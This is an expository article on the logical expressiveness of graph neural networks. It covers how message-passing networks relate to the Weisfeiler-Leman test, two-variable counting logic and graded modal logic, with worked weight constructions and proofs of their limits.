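# Graph neural networks and two-variable counting logic: which formulas a network can compute, learn and yield

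## Graph neural networks and two-variable counting logic

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Chemists use such networks to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other uses include recommendation on social networks and the completion of knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. An ordinary neural network is poorly suited to graphs because it takes a fixed-length list of numbers. As Schwarzentruber (2026) explains in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, graphs vary in size, and the same graph has many descriptions, one for each order of listing its nodes. A graph neural network applies the same small computation at every node, so it runs on graphs of any size and its output does not depend on the order in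 which the nodes are listed.

Many graph neural networks answer a yes-or-no question about each node. A formula of first-order logic can do the same. For example, "x is red and has a blue neighbour" is true of some nodes and false of others. We can therefore ask whether a given network and a given formula always agree. This is useful because people can read formulas, and because logicians have worked out in detail what various logics can and cannot express. If a kind of network matches a logic, those results also apply to the network. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) set up the comparison in the form that later work follows. It uses FOC2, a logic that allows only two variable names but has quantifiers that count, as in "at least three nodes". Researchers have since asked which FOC2 formulas a network can compute, whether training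 finds them, and how far one can turn a trained network back into a formula.

### Coloured graphs and local networks

The graphs in this literature are mostly finite and undirected, with no edge from a node to itself and at most one edge between any two nodes. Each node has a colour from a fixed finite list. The colour represents what the data records about the node, such as the chemical element of an atom. Two nodes are neighbours if there is an edge between them. A *node classifier* is a function that assigns true or false to every node of every graph.

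A *local network* (the papers write AC-GNN, for aggregate-combine graph neural network) is one way to specify a node classifier. It starts by giving each node a vector that encodes its colour. With two colours, a red node gets (1, 0) and a blue node gets (0, 1). A layer then replaces the vector h(v) of every node v by a new one:

h′(v) = COM( h(v), AGG{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

The braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection that keeps repetitions, so three neighbours with the same vector count three times. The *aggregation function* AGG merges the multiset into one vector, and the combination function COM merges the result with the node's own vector. A local network has a fixed number L of layers, each with its own AGG and COM. After the last layer, a final function turns each node's vector into true or false, for instance by comparing a number with a threshold.

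A common choice, which Barceló and colleagues call a simple network, takes the sum as AGG and sets COM(h, s) = f(hC + sA + b). Here s is the sum over the neighbours, C and A are matrices and b is a vector, all three set by training, and f is a fixed non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0. Take four nodes a, b, c and d, with a and d red, b and c blue, and edges a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d. Let the layer produce a single number per node. Choose C so that it picks out the "red" entry of the node's own vector, choose A so that it picks out the "blue" entry of the sum, and let b be −2. The layer then computes

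h′(v) = ReLU( [1 if v is red, otherwise 0] + [number of blue neighbours of v] − 2 )

| Node | Own vector | Neighbours | Sum over neighbours | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | b, c | (0, 2) | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | a, c | (1, 1) | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| c | (0, 1) | a, b, d | (2, 1) | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| d | (1, 0) | c | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

If the final function returns true for outputs of at least 1, the network labels node a true and the other nodes false. Node a is also the only red node in this graph with at least two blue neighbours.

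A second layer would repeat the process on the new numbers, and the output at d would then depend on a and b, which are two steps away. After L layers, nothing more than L steps from a node can influence its vector. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) gives a sharper statement using the *unravelling* of a graph at a node v, which is the tree of all paths of length at most L that start at v. A network with L layers gives the same answer at v in the graph and at the root of this tree. Paths may revisit nodes, so in the example the unravelling of depth two at d has d at the root, c below it, and below c the nodes a, b and a second copy of d. A local network therefore cannot determine whether that last node is d again or a different node that looks like d.

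### Formulas as node classifiers

First-order formulas about coloured graphs start from atomic statements: Red(x) for "x is red", E(x, y) for "there is an edge between x and y", and x = y. One joins these with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with the quantifiers ∃ (there is a node) and ∀ (for all nodes). A variable that no quantifier governs is free. A formula with exactly one free variable holds at some nodes of a graph and fails at the rest, so it defines a node classifier. Barceló and colleagues give this example:

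Red(x) ∧ ∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) ) ∧ ∃z ( E(x, z) ∧ Green(z) )

The formula holds at the red nodes that have both a blue and a green neighbour. It contains three variable names but needs only two. The first bracket closes before z appears, so y can replace z without changing the meaning. *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* (Cai, Fürer and Immerman, 1992) compares this to reusing a variable in a computer program once its old value is no longer needed.

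Reuse has limits. Consider the property "x is red, and some node not joined to x has at least two blue neighbours". Written out directly, it takes four names:

Red(x) ∧ ∃y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃z ∃w ( E(y, z) ∧ E(y, w) ∧ z ≠ w ∧ Blue(z) ∧ Blue(w) ) )

Inside the innermost bracket the formula no longer refers to x, so the name x is available there and can replace w:

Red(x) ∧ ∃y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃z ∃x ( E(y, z) ∧ E(y, x) ∧ z ≠ x ∧ Blue(z) ∧ Blue(x) ) )

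That leaves three names, and Barceló and colleagues note that no equivalent formula has fewer. The obstacle is the phrase "at least two". To express that y has two different blue neighbours, the formula must refer to y and to both neighbours at the same time. A *counting quantifier* removes the obstacle. For a positive integer N, ∃≥N y means "there are at least N different nodes y such that", and with it two names are enough:

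Red(x) ∧ ∃y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x ( E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x) ) )

(Nothing in any of the three versions stops y from being x itself, since no node has an edge to itself. A red node with two blue neighbours of its own satisfies the formula.)

Schwarzentruber gives a short proof that two-variable logic without counting cannot express that a node has two neighbours. The proof compares a triangle, where every node has two neighbours, with a single edge between two nodes, where each node has one. All nodes have the same colour. Two players play a game on these graphs using two pairs of markers, one pair for each variable. The first player puts a marker on a node of either graph, and the second player must put its twin on a node of the other graph. The two markers must be on the same node in both graphs or in neither, and on neighbours in both or in neither. The marked nodes in a graph are always either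 one node or two neighbours. Both patterns occur in both graphs, so the second player can always reply, and no two-variable formula without counting tells the graphs apart. In the game for the logic with counting, the first player may begin a move by choosing a set of nodes, and the second player must choose a set of equal size in the other graph. The first player wins by choosing all three nodes of the triangle, because the other graph has only two.

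Counting quantifiers let formulas use fewer variables. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives the example "every node has at least d neighbours", which needs two variables with counting quantifiers and d + 1 without them. Counting quantifiers do not make first-order logic as a whole more expressive, because N ordinary quantifiers and a list of inequalities can always replace ∃≥N.

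### The grammars of FOC2 and graded modal logic

*FOC2*, which many papers write C2, is first-order logic with counting quantifiers and only the two variable names x and y. The following rules generate its formulas, where Col stands for any colour, N for any positive integer, and the names x and y may trade places:

φ ::= Col(x) | E(x, y) | x = y | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ∃≥N x φ

The remaining symbols are abbreviations. The ordinary ∃ means ∃≥1, "for all x, φ" means ¬∃≥1 x ¬φ, and "exactly N" means "at least N and not at least N + 1". An FOC2 classifier is an FOC2 formula with one free variable. Even with only two variable names, the logic can express fairly complex properties. Cai and colleagues use it to say, for example, that exactly 17 nodes in a graph have exactly five neighbours each.

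*Graded modal logic* is the part of FOC2 in which every quantifier ranges over the neighbours of the current node only:

φ(x) ::= Col(x) | ¬φ(x) | φ(x) ∧ ψ(x) | ∃≥N y ( E(x, y) ∧ φ(y) )

After the step from x to y, y is the current node and the next quantifier can reuse the name x, so two names suffice at any depth of nesting. Since there is always exactly one current node, the usual notation omits the variables, and ◇≥N φ means "at least N neighbours satisfy φ". The property from the worked layer, "red with at least two blue neighbours", becomes Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue. The formula ¬◇≥2 ◇≥11 Red, which adapts an example of Grohe's to colours, holds at a node if at most one of its neighbours has more than ten red neighbours. The depth of a formula is the greatest number of nested ◇ operators. A formula of depth L, like a network with L layers, depends only on the unravelling of depth L. Researchers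 in knowledge representation call the same logic ALCQ, a description logic on which the web ontology language OWL 2 relies.

The grammar of graded modal logic excludes every statement about nodes that no path connects to the current node. For example, ∃y Green(y), "there is a green node somewhere", is a formula of FOC2 but not of graded modal logic. The grammar also excludes the two-variable formula above about a node not joined to x, because it does not allow ¬E(x, y) as the condition on a quantifier.

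### When a network captures a formula

Barceló and colleagues say that a network *captures* a formula φ(x) if, for every graph and every node v in it, the network labels v true exactly when φ holds at v. The same network, with a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, must be right on graphs of every size.

The one-layer network from the worked example shows how demanding this is. It agrees with Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue on the four-node graph, but at a blue node with three blue neighbours it computes 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 and wrongly returns true. Increasing the weight on redness restricts the error to larger graphs. If redness counts for 10 and the bias is −11, a red node needs two blue neighbours to reach 1, while a blue node needs twelve. This network is correct on every graph with at most twelve nodes and wrong at a blue node with twelve blue neighbours. A weight of 1,000 moves the first error to graphs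 of about a thousand nodes. No weight removes the error, but a network with a second layer can capture the formula.

The literature calls this strict requirement the uniform setting. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) treats it alongside a non-uniform setting, which considers each graph size separately. In the non-uniform setting, the sequence of one-layer networks with ever larger weights would count as a success. The uniform setting is the natural one for asking what a trained network has learned, since training produces one set of weights, which users then apply to graphs larger than any in the training data. Testing is inconclusive in this setting, because a test set of graphs with up to twelve nodes would never reveal that the second network above fails on larger graphs.

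### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

An older procedure, the *Weisfeiler-Leman test* or WL test, connects networks to FOC2. Mathematicians devised it to check whether two graphs are the same up to the naming of their nodes. The test recolours nodes in rounds. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they have the same current colour and the same multiset of neighbours' current colours. The test stops when a round splits no group of equally coloured nodes.

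Take a path of five grey nodes, 1–2–3–4–5. In the first round, nodes 1 and 5 have one grey neighbour and nodes 2, 3 and 4 have two, so the test gives the ends a new colour P and the inner nodes a new colour Q. The second round splits the inner nodes:

| Node | Start | After round 1 | What round 2 records | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey | P | P, with neighbour Q | R |
| 2 | grey | Q | Q, with neighbours P and Q | S |
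| 3 | grey | Q | Q, with neighbours Q and Q | T |
| 4 | grey | Q | Q, with neighbours P and Q | S |
| 5 | grey | P | P, with neighbour Q | R |

A third round separates no more nodes. Nodes 1 and 5 correctly end with the same colour, since they are mirror images of each other. But the test can also give the same colour to nodes that differ. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate cycle of four nodes. Every node has exactly two neighbours, so all seven share one colour in every round, although only three of them lie on a triangle.

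A round of the WL test has the same form as a layer of a local network, with colours in place of vectors. Morris and colleagues, and independently Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, formalised this resemblance as a theorem. The version in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, a shorter workshop paper by Barceló, Pérez and colleagues, states that if the WL test gives two nodes the same colour after L rounds, then every local network with L layers classifies them alike.

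The proof is by induction on the layers. At the start, nodes of the same colour have the same vector. Suppose that nodes with the same colour after t rounds also have the same vector after t layers. Two nodes that share a colour after round t + 1 must have shared a colour after round t, and the multisets of their neighbours' colours must have matched. So their own vectors are equal after layer t, and the multisets of their neighbours' vectors are equal too. AGG and COM then receive identical inputs at both nodes and return identical outputs. This holds for any weights and any choice of the functions AGG and COM, so training cannot produce a local network that labels the triangle true and the four-cycle false in the graph of Morris and colleagues.

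Networks can also reach this bound. Morris and colleagues proved that, for any given graph and number of rounds, some choice of weights makes a network of simple sum layers separate every pair of nodes that the WL test separates. Xu and colleagues, who worked with whole graphs instead of single nodes, found that AGG and COM must never map two different inputs to the same output if a network is to reach the bound. Sums can meet this condition if the multisets have bounded size and the network first encodes the neighbours' vectors suitably. Averaging doesn't meet it, because a node with one red and one blue neighbour has the same average as a node with two of each.

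The second classical theorem concerns logic and is almost thirty years older. Cai and colleagues proved that the WL test gives two nodes of a graph the same final colour exactly when the two nodes satisfy the same FOC2 formulas. In one direction, the proof translates colours into formulas. Node 3 of the path received its own colour T because both of its neighbours have two neighbours themselves, and the formula

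∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x E(y, x) )

holds at node 3 and nowhere else on the path. A similar formula exists for every colour in every round, so nodes with different colours always differ on some formula. The other direction uses the marker game with sets. If two nodes have the same final colour, the second player can answer any chosen set by picking, for each colour, as many neighbours and as many non-neighbours of the marked node as the first player's set contains. The second player thus never loses, and no FOC2 formula separates the nodes.

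The test that Cai and colleagues analyse counts, for each colour, a node's neighbours and also its non-neighbours. Counting non-neighbours is redundant when comparing two nodes in the same graph, because the number of non-neighbours of a colour is the total number of nodes of that colour minus the number of neighbours, and the total is the same for both nodes. The totals can differ between graphs, so the extra count can distinguish nodes in different graphs that the neighbours-only test cannot. Grohe's example is a pair of cycles of different lengths. If the cycles have five and six grey nodes, the neighbours-only test gives all eleven nodes the same colour in every round, yet the FOC2 formula "there are at least six nodes" is true only in the longer cycle. Grohe proves that for nodes in different graphs, the neighbours-only test corresponds to graded modal logic rather than FOC2.

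On any one graph, local networks, the WL test and FOC2 formulas separate exactly the same pairs of nodes. The two theorems do not imply that some local network captures each FOC2 formula, although Barceló and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to conclude this. The theorems concern pairs of nodes and allow a different network for every graph, whereas capturing a formula takes a single network that works on all graphs. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, call the first notion "distinguishing power" and the second "logical expressiveness". Barceló and colleagues showed that local networks do not compute all FOC2 classifiers, despite having equal distinguishing power.

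## Building a network that computes a given formula

Local networks can compute every classifier in graded modal logic, the part of FOC2 whose quantifiers range over neighbours only. Barceló and colleagues proved this by showing how to turn any formula in this logic into the weights of a network that computes it. The method requires no training because the weights come directly from the formula.

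### From subformulas to weights

The subformulas of a formula are all the formulas that occur in it, including the formula itself. We list them as φ1, φ2, …, φL, with each one after its own parts, so that φL is the whole formula. The network gives every node a vector of L numbers, one for each subformula. Coordinate ℓ at node v should end up as 1 if φℓ holds at v and 0 otherwise. At the start, the coordinate for the node's colour is 1 and all others are 0.

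Every layer is a simple layer as in the previous section, with the same weights each time:

h′(v) = σ( h(v)C + s(v)A + b )

As before, s(v) is the sum over the neighbours. C and A are L × L matrices, and b is a vector of length L. The activation function is the *clipped ReLU*, σ(x) = min(max(0, x), 1), which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

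The vectors are rows, so the entry of C in row k and column ℓ is the weight of the node's old coordinate k in its new coordinate ℓ. The same entry of A is the weight of the neighbours' total in coordinate k. One can therefore fill in the matrices one column at a time, and column ℓ depends only on how φℓ is put together:

| Form of φℓ | Non-zero entries in column ℓ | New value of coordinate ℓ |
|---|---|---|
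| a colour | C(ℓ, ℓ) = 1 | σ( hℓ ) |
| φj ∧ φk | C(j, ℓ) = C(k, ℓ) = 1 and bℓ = −1 | σ( hj + hk − 1 ) |
| ¬φk | C(k, ℓ) = −1 and bℓ = 1 | σ( 1 − hk ) |
| ◇≥N φk | A(k, ℓ) = 1 and bℓ = −N + 1 | σ( sk − N + 1 ) |

Suppose the coordinates on the right already hold the correct zeros and ones. For a conjunction, hj + hk − 1 is 1 if both parts hold and otherwise 0 or −1, which σ turns into 0. For a negation, 1 − hk swaps 0 and 1. For "at least N neighbours", sk is the number of neighbours at which φk holds. Because sk is a whole number, sk − N + 1 is at least 1 if there are enough such neighbours and at most 0 otherwise, and σ clips it to exactly 1 or 0. After L layers, the final function returns true at the nodes whose last coordinate is 1.

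### A worked example

Take the formula Red ∧ ¬◇≥2 Blue, "red, and not at least two blue neighbours". It has five subformulas:

- φ1 = Red
- φ2 = Blue
- φ3 = ◇≥2 Blue
- φ4 = ¬φ3
- φ5 = φ1 ∧ φ4

The rules in the table above give these weights, and all other entries of C and A are 0:

| Column | Non-zero entries of C | Non-zero entries of A | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C(1, 1) = 1 | none | 0 |
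| 2 | C(2, 2) = 1 | none | 0 |
| 3 | none | A(2, 3) = 1 | −1 |
| 4 | C(3, 4) = −1 | none | 1 |
| 5 | C(1, 5) = C(4, 5) = 1 | none | −1 |

The matrix A has a single non-zero entry because the formula refers to neighbours only once, to count the blue ones. The layer keeps coordinates 1 and 2 and sets coordinates 3, 4 and 5 to σ(s2 − 1), σ(1 − h3) and σ(h1 + h4 − 1).

The four-node graph from the previous section contains both kinds of red node. Node a is red with two blue neighbours, so the formula fails there. Node d is red with one blue neighbour, so the formula holds. The two nodes start with the same vector and then develop as follows:

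| After layer | Vector at a (s2 = 2) | Vector at d (s2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 5 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) |

After layer 1, coordinates 3 and 4 at node a are both 1, although φ4 is the negation of φ3. This happens because layer 1 computes coordinate 4 from the starting value of coordinate 3, which is 0. Layer 2 corrects coordinate 4 but computes coordinate 5 from the old, wrong value, so a network that stopped after two layers would wrongly label node a as true. Layer 3 corrects coordinate 5, and nothing changes afterwards. At the blue nodes, coordinate 5 is always 0, because h1 is 0 there and h4 − 1 is never positive.

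The one-layer network in the previous section failed because a large number of blue neighbours could make up for a node not being red. That can't happen here because the network applies σ to the number of blue neighbours before combining it with anything else, so ten thousand blue neighbours have the same effect as two.

### Why the final answer is always right

Induction along the list of subformulas shows that coordinate ℓ is correct at every node after layer ℓ and every later layer.

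If φℓ is a colour, its coordinate is correct from the start, and σ leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Otherwise φℓ has one or two parts, which come earlier in the list. Let φk be one of them, so k < ℓ. For any i ≥ ℓ, layer i uses the values that coordinate k had after layer i − 1. Since i − 1 ≥ k, those values are correct by the induction hypothesis, both at the node itself and at all its neighbours. The calculation for the relevant row of the table then gives the correct value for φℓ.

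Early errors do not persist, because only the colour coordinates feed into themselves. Every layer recomputes each of the other coordinates from coordinates earlier in the list, so correct values spread from the front of the list to the back. The argument does not depend on the size of the graph or the number of neighbours, so the same weights work on every graph, as the definition of capturing requires.

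### Fewer layers, other sums, inexact weights

The recipe uses one layer per subformula, which is often more than necessary. A coordinate becomes correct one layer after its parts do, so in the example every coordinate is correct after three layers. Grohe presents a version in which each layer copies the existing coordinates and adds a new one. This version uses one layer for each subformula that isn't a colour, which also makes three in the example, and no coordinate ever holds a wrong value. But its matrices differ from layer to layer, whereas Barceló and colleagues use the same C, A and b throughout.

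A stronger combination function can save more layers. Many networks in practice use a small feed-forward network, which applies several matrix steps in a row instead of the single step of a simple network. It can compute all the "and"s and "not"s between one ◇ and the next without aggregating over the neighbours again. The number of message-passing layers then depends on how deeply the ◇ operators are nested, and hardly on the length of the formula. Grohe points out that this adds no expressive power, since several simple layers can compute the same function as one layer with a longer COM.

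The recipe also doesn't need the full sum over neighbours, because it only has to check whether a count reaches N. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, replace the sum with an aggregation that adds only the k largest values in each coordinate, where k can be the largest N in the formula. With k = 2, a node with fifty blue neighbours gets s2 = 2, and σ(2 − 1) is 1 as before. Replacing the sum with a mean or a maximum, however, changes which formulas a network can capture, as a later section explains. Another matrix, applied to a sum over all nodes of the graph, extends the recipe to statements about non-neighbours.

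As for the weights, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2024), in *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?*, note that the matrices need only the entries −1, 0 and 1, and that b needs only whole numbers. A computer can store such weights exactly. But the zeros really do have to be zero. Suppose the entry of A in row 1 and column 3, which links red neighbours to φ3, were 0.001. A node with 2,000 red neighbours and no blue ones would then get σ(2 − 1) = 1 in coordinate 3, as if it had two blue neighbours. Any non-zero value in that position causes an error at some node with enough red neighbours. So a trained network could come very close to these weights, behave perfectly on graphs of ordinary size, and still not capture the formula. (Whether training gets close at all is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

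In practice, networks compute with floating-point numbers rather than real numbers, so they round their results. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (2024) covers recurrent networks, which repeat a layer without a fixed limit. It shows that they can express the same properties as a rule-based modal logic with counting if they use floats, and as a modal logic that allows infinitely long formulas if they use reals.

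### What the activation function has to do

Barceló and colleagues left open whether the recipe works with other activation functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Later papers have answered this for most common ones.

A network needs some activation function. *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions* (Barceló, Geerts and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that have none and only compare the final number with 0. A walk is a route along edges that may revisit nodes. The output of such a network at a node v is a weighted sum of the number of walks of each length from v and the number that end at a node of each colour. The network therefore cannot compute even the conjunction "some red neighbour and some blue neighbour". In a graph consisting only of a white node v and its two neighbours, the neighbours can be coloured red and red, red and blue, or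 blue and blue. The output is linear in the colours, so its value for the mixed colouring is halfway between the other two. If it is positive for the mixed colouring, where the conjunction is true, it is also positive for at least one of the others, where the conjunction is false.

The same matrices also work if clipped ReLU is replaced by the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. This is because the recipe applies σ only to whole numbers, where the two functions agree. The 2025 paper proves a more general result about activation functions that have one constant value below some point and a different constant value above another. These functions all give the same expressive power if the weights are rational and the network may also contain layers without activation. They include the sign function and the piecewise linear "hard" versions of the sigmoid and of tanh.

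Ordinary ReLU, max(0, x), is much more common in practice, and it keeps growing instead of levelling off at 1. The difference of two ReLUs does level off. Barceló, Lanzinger and colleagues (2026), in *The Boolean Power of ReLU*, use the identity

σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

For example, five blue neighbours give x = 4 in coordinate 3 of the worked example, and ReLU(4) − ReLU(3) = 1. Converting the whole network means replacing each old coordinate with two new ones, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). The next layer already takes a weighted sum, so it can subtract by giving the second coordinate the opposite weight. This doubles the length of the vectors but adds no layers. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) accordingly states the theorem for standard components. For every graded modal formula, there is a network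 that captures it by summing over neighbours and using ordinary ReLU feed-forward networks with rational weights as combination functions.

The recipe relies on σ being exactly constant below 0 and above 1, so that its output doesn't depend on how far a count exceeds N or falls short of it. It doesn't work for the sigmoid, tanh or any non-constant ratio of polynomials, because none of these is constant on any interval. In *The logic of rational graph neural networks*, Khalife (2023) proved that networks whose activations are ratios of polynomials cannot express some graded modal formulas, even with arbitrary real weights. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto then proved the same for the sigmoid and tanh.

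Their counterexample is the formula "every neighbour has at least two neighbours". They compare two trees in which the root has m children, and all but one of these children have k leaves each. The remaining child has no leaves in the first tree and one in the second, so it has one neighbour in the first and two in the second, counting the root. The formula is therefore false at the root of the first tree and true at the root of the second, and a network built with the recipe outputs 0 and 1 respectively. In a sigmoid network, the root receives a sum over its m children, only one of which differs between the trees. As m and k grow, either the sigmoid saturates or the difference was already negligible, and the two outputs approach the same limit whatever the weights are.

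This theorem uses a slightly stricter standard than capturing, requiring outputs of at least 1 − ε for true and at most ε for false, for some fixed ε below one half. The theorem does not rule out a sigmoid network that stays on the correct side of a threshold by an ever smaller margin, but such a network would be of little use on large graphs, where rounding errors would exceed the margin. There is still no full description of which activation functions suffice.

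The failure also matters less if nodes have a limited number of neighbours. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto combine a few sigmoids into a function that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and is flat at both points. Each time this function is applied to a value near 0 or 1, it roughly squares the error. If no node has more than Δ neighbours, the error has to shrink to around 1/Δ before the network sums over neighbours, which takes about log log Δ repetitions. For a formula with d subformulas, counting repeats, their bound on the size of each combination network is about 23d when Δ is a thousand and about 27d when Δ is a million. So a sigmoid network of fixed size can handle almost any graph that occurs in practice, but not all graphs.

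They checked this numerically by running the recipe's matrices on the pairs of trees, once with clipped ReLU and once with repeated applications of a smooth function based on the arctangent. With clipped ReLU, the outputs for the two trees differed by 1 at every size. With up to eight repetitions of the smooth function, the network separated trees of more than about 1,500 nodes poorly. Ten repetitions were enough to keep the difference close to 1 up to 4,000 nodes for the formula above, and twelve for a longer formula about colours.

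ReLU and clipped ReLU both suffice for graded modal logic, but they are not equivalent in general. The 2026 paper on ReLU gives a property, on graphs where some nodes are marked, that a ReLU network can compute directly but a clipped ReLU network cannot compute. For a node v, each neighbour w contributes max(0, m − u + 1), where m and u are the numbers of w's marked and unmarked neighbours. The property holds at v if these contributions add up to more than d − 4, where d is the number of v's neighbours.

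To show that clipped ReLU cannot do this, the proof uses graphs in which v has neighbours with opposite values, such as 200 and −200 before activation. A layer without activation adds these up and they cancel. Clipping turns them into 1 and 0, which loses their size, while ReLU turns them into 200 and 0, which preserves the size of the positive value. The paper then constructs two large graphs whose totals lie just above and just below the threshold, and proves that any given clipped network gives v the same result in both. This settled a question that the 2025 paper left open. An AI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro, generated the proof from a single prompt.

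Soeteman and colleagues prove that no local network with sum aggregation and ReLU feed-forward combination functions computes "v has an even number of neighbours". Some other continuous combination function does, for instance one using cos²(πm/2), which is 1 when the number of neighbours m is even and 0 when it is odd. No first-order formula expresses this property either. Soeteman and colleagues note that ReLU networks can compute every first-order classifier that networks with arbitrary combination functions can.

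## The limit of local message passing

Local networks compute every formula of graded modal logic, but FOC2 also contains formulas outside that logic, and local networks cannot compute all of them. The two theorems about the WL test imply only that whenever an FOC2 formula is true at one node of a graph and false at another, some local network gives different answers at those two nodes.

### Why separating nodes is not enough

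The inference fails because that network may depend on the graph, whereas capturing a formula takes one network for all graphs. Barceló and colleagues show the difference with the formula "x is red and some node is green":

Red(x) ∧ ∃y Green(y)

On any single graph, a network with no layers can compute this formula. If the graph has a green node, the formula holds at exactly the red nodes, so the network can return true at those nodes only. If the graph has no green node, the formula holds nowhere, so the network can always return false. But to capture the formula, one network would have to do the first on every graph with a green node and the second on every other graph, and the theorems don't provide such a network.

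Grohe proves a stronger version in which a single network separates everything the test separates on graphs with at most n nodes, though the network still depends on n.

### A green node out of reach

Suppose that a local network with L layers did capture "x is red and some node is green". Take a chain of L + 2 red nodes. The formula is false at the first node, so the network returns false there. Now recolour the last node green. The formula becomes true at the first node, but the green node is L + 1 steps away, and each layer carries information only one step. For L = 2 the chain has four nodes, and the vectors in the two versions of the chain compare as follows:

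| After layer | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same | same | same | different |
| 1 | same | same | may differ | may differ |
| 2 | same | may differ | may differ | may differ |

The vector at node 1 is the same in both chains after the last layer, so the network also returns false for the second chain, where the correct answer is true.

A third layer would help with this chain but not with a chain of five nodes. Letting the number of layers grow with the graph, for instance by repeating the same layer once for every edge, does not solve the problem either. Barceló and colleagues show this with an even smaller graph, which has two nodes, v and u, and no edge. When v is red, the formula is true at v if u is green and false if u is red. Since v has no neighbours, every layer computes its new vector from its old vector and an empty multiset, so the colour of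 u has no effect. Both versions of the graph have the same number of nodes and edges, so a rule that sets the number of layers by the size of the graph gives both the same number. The network therefore gives the same answer at v in both versions, however many layers it has.

The same reasoning applies to many other FOC2 formulas. One is the earlier example, which is true at a node x if x is red and some node not joined to x has at least two blue neighbours. Another is true at every node if the graph contains an isolated node, and at no node otherwise.

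### Unravellings

Local networks also fail to compute some properties that do not depend on distant nodes. Whether a node lies on a triangle depends only on its neighbours and the edges between them, but the earlier example of a triangle and a four-cycle showed that no local network computes this property. This is because a local network's output at a node depends only on the node's unravelling, the tree of all paths of bounded length that start at that node.

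In such a tree, the children of a path are its extensions by one more step, and each path has the colour of the node where it ends. For a triangle with nodes a, b and c and a six-cycle with nodes 1 to 6, all grey, the unravellings of depth two look like this:

```
   triangle, from a          six-cycle, from 1

          a                         1
        /   \                     /   \
       b     c                   2     6
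      / \   / \                 / \   / \
     a   c a   b               1   3 1   5
```

The labels show where each path ends, but they are not part of the tree, which records only colours. Without the labels, the two trees are identical at every depth, because every node in both graphs has two grey neighbours, so every tree node above the bottom level has two grey children.

The vector at v after t layers depends only on the unravelling of depth t at v. The proof is the same induction as for the WL test, with unravellings in place of colours. The induction step holds because the unravelling of depth t + 1 at v contains everything that layer t + 1 uses. The subtrees below its root are the unravellings of depth t at the neighbours of v, and removing its bottom level leaves the unravelling of depth t at v.

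A local network with L layers thus gives the same output at any two nodes with the same unravelling of depth L, even in different graphs. It cannot return true on the triangle and false on the six-cycle.

One can also run the network on the tree itself, as Wałęga and Cuenca Grau do, but then each node must receive vectors only from its children. For example, if a graph has a single edge between v and u, its unravelling of depth two at v is a chain of three nodes with the colours of v, u and v. The middle node has one child, just as u has one neighbour. If its parent also counted as a neighbour, the middle node would have two neighbours, and a network that checks for a neighbour with two neighbours would give the wrong answer at the root.

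### Otto's theorem

A graded modal formula of depth L also depends only on the unravelling of depth L. Otto (2019) proved in *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation* that, up to equivalence, no other first-order formulas depend only on unravellings.

Otto states the theorem in terms of *graded bisimulations*. A graded bisimulation is a relation that links nodes of one graph to nodes of another. Linked nodes must have the same colour. Moreover, for any k different neighbours of one node, there must be k different neighbours of the other that are linked to them one to one. In finite graphs, some graded bisimulation links two nodes exactly when their unravellings are the same at every depth. The theorem then reads:

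*Let φ(x) be a first-order formula that has the same truth value at any two nodes of finite graphs whose unravellings are the same at every depth. Then some graded modal formula is equivalent to φ(x) on all finite graphs.*

In 2000, Maarten de Rijke proved a version that covers both finite and infinite graphs, and listed the version for finite graphs alone as an open problem. The finite version does not follow from his result because it assumes less about φ, which has to respect unravellings only on finite graphs.

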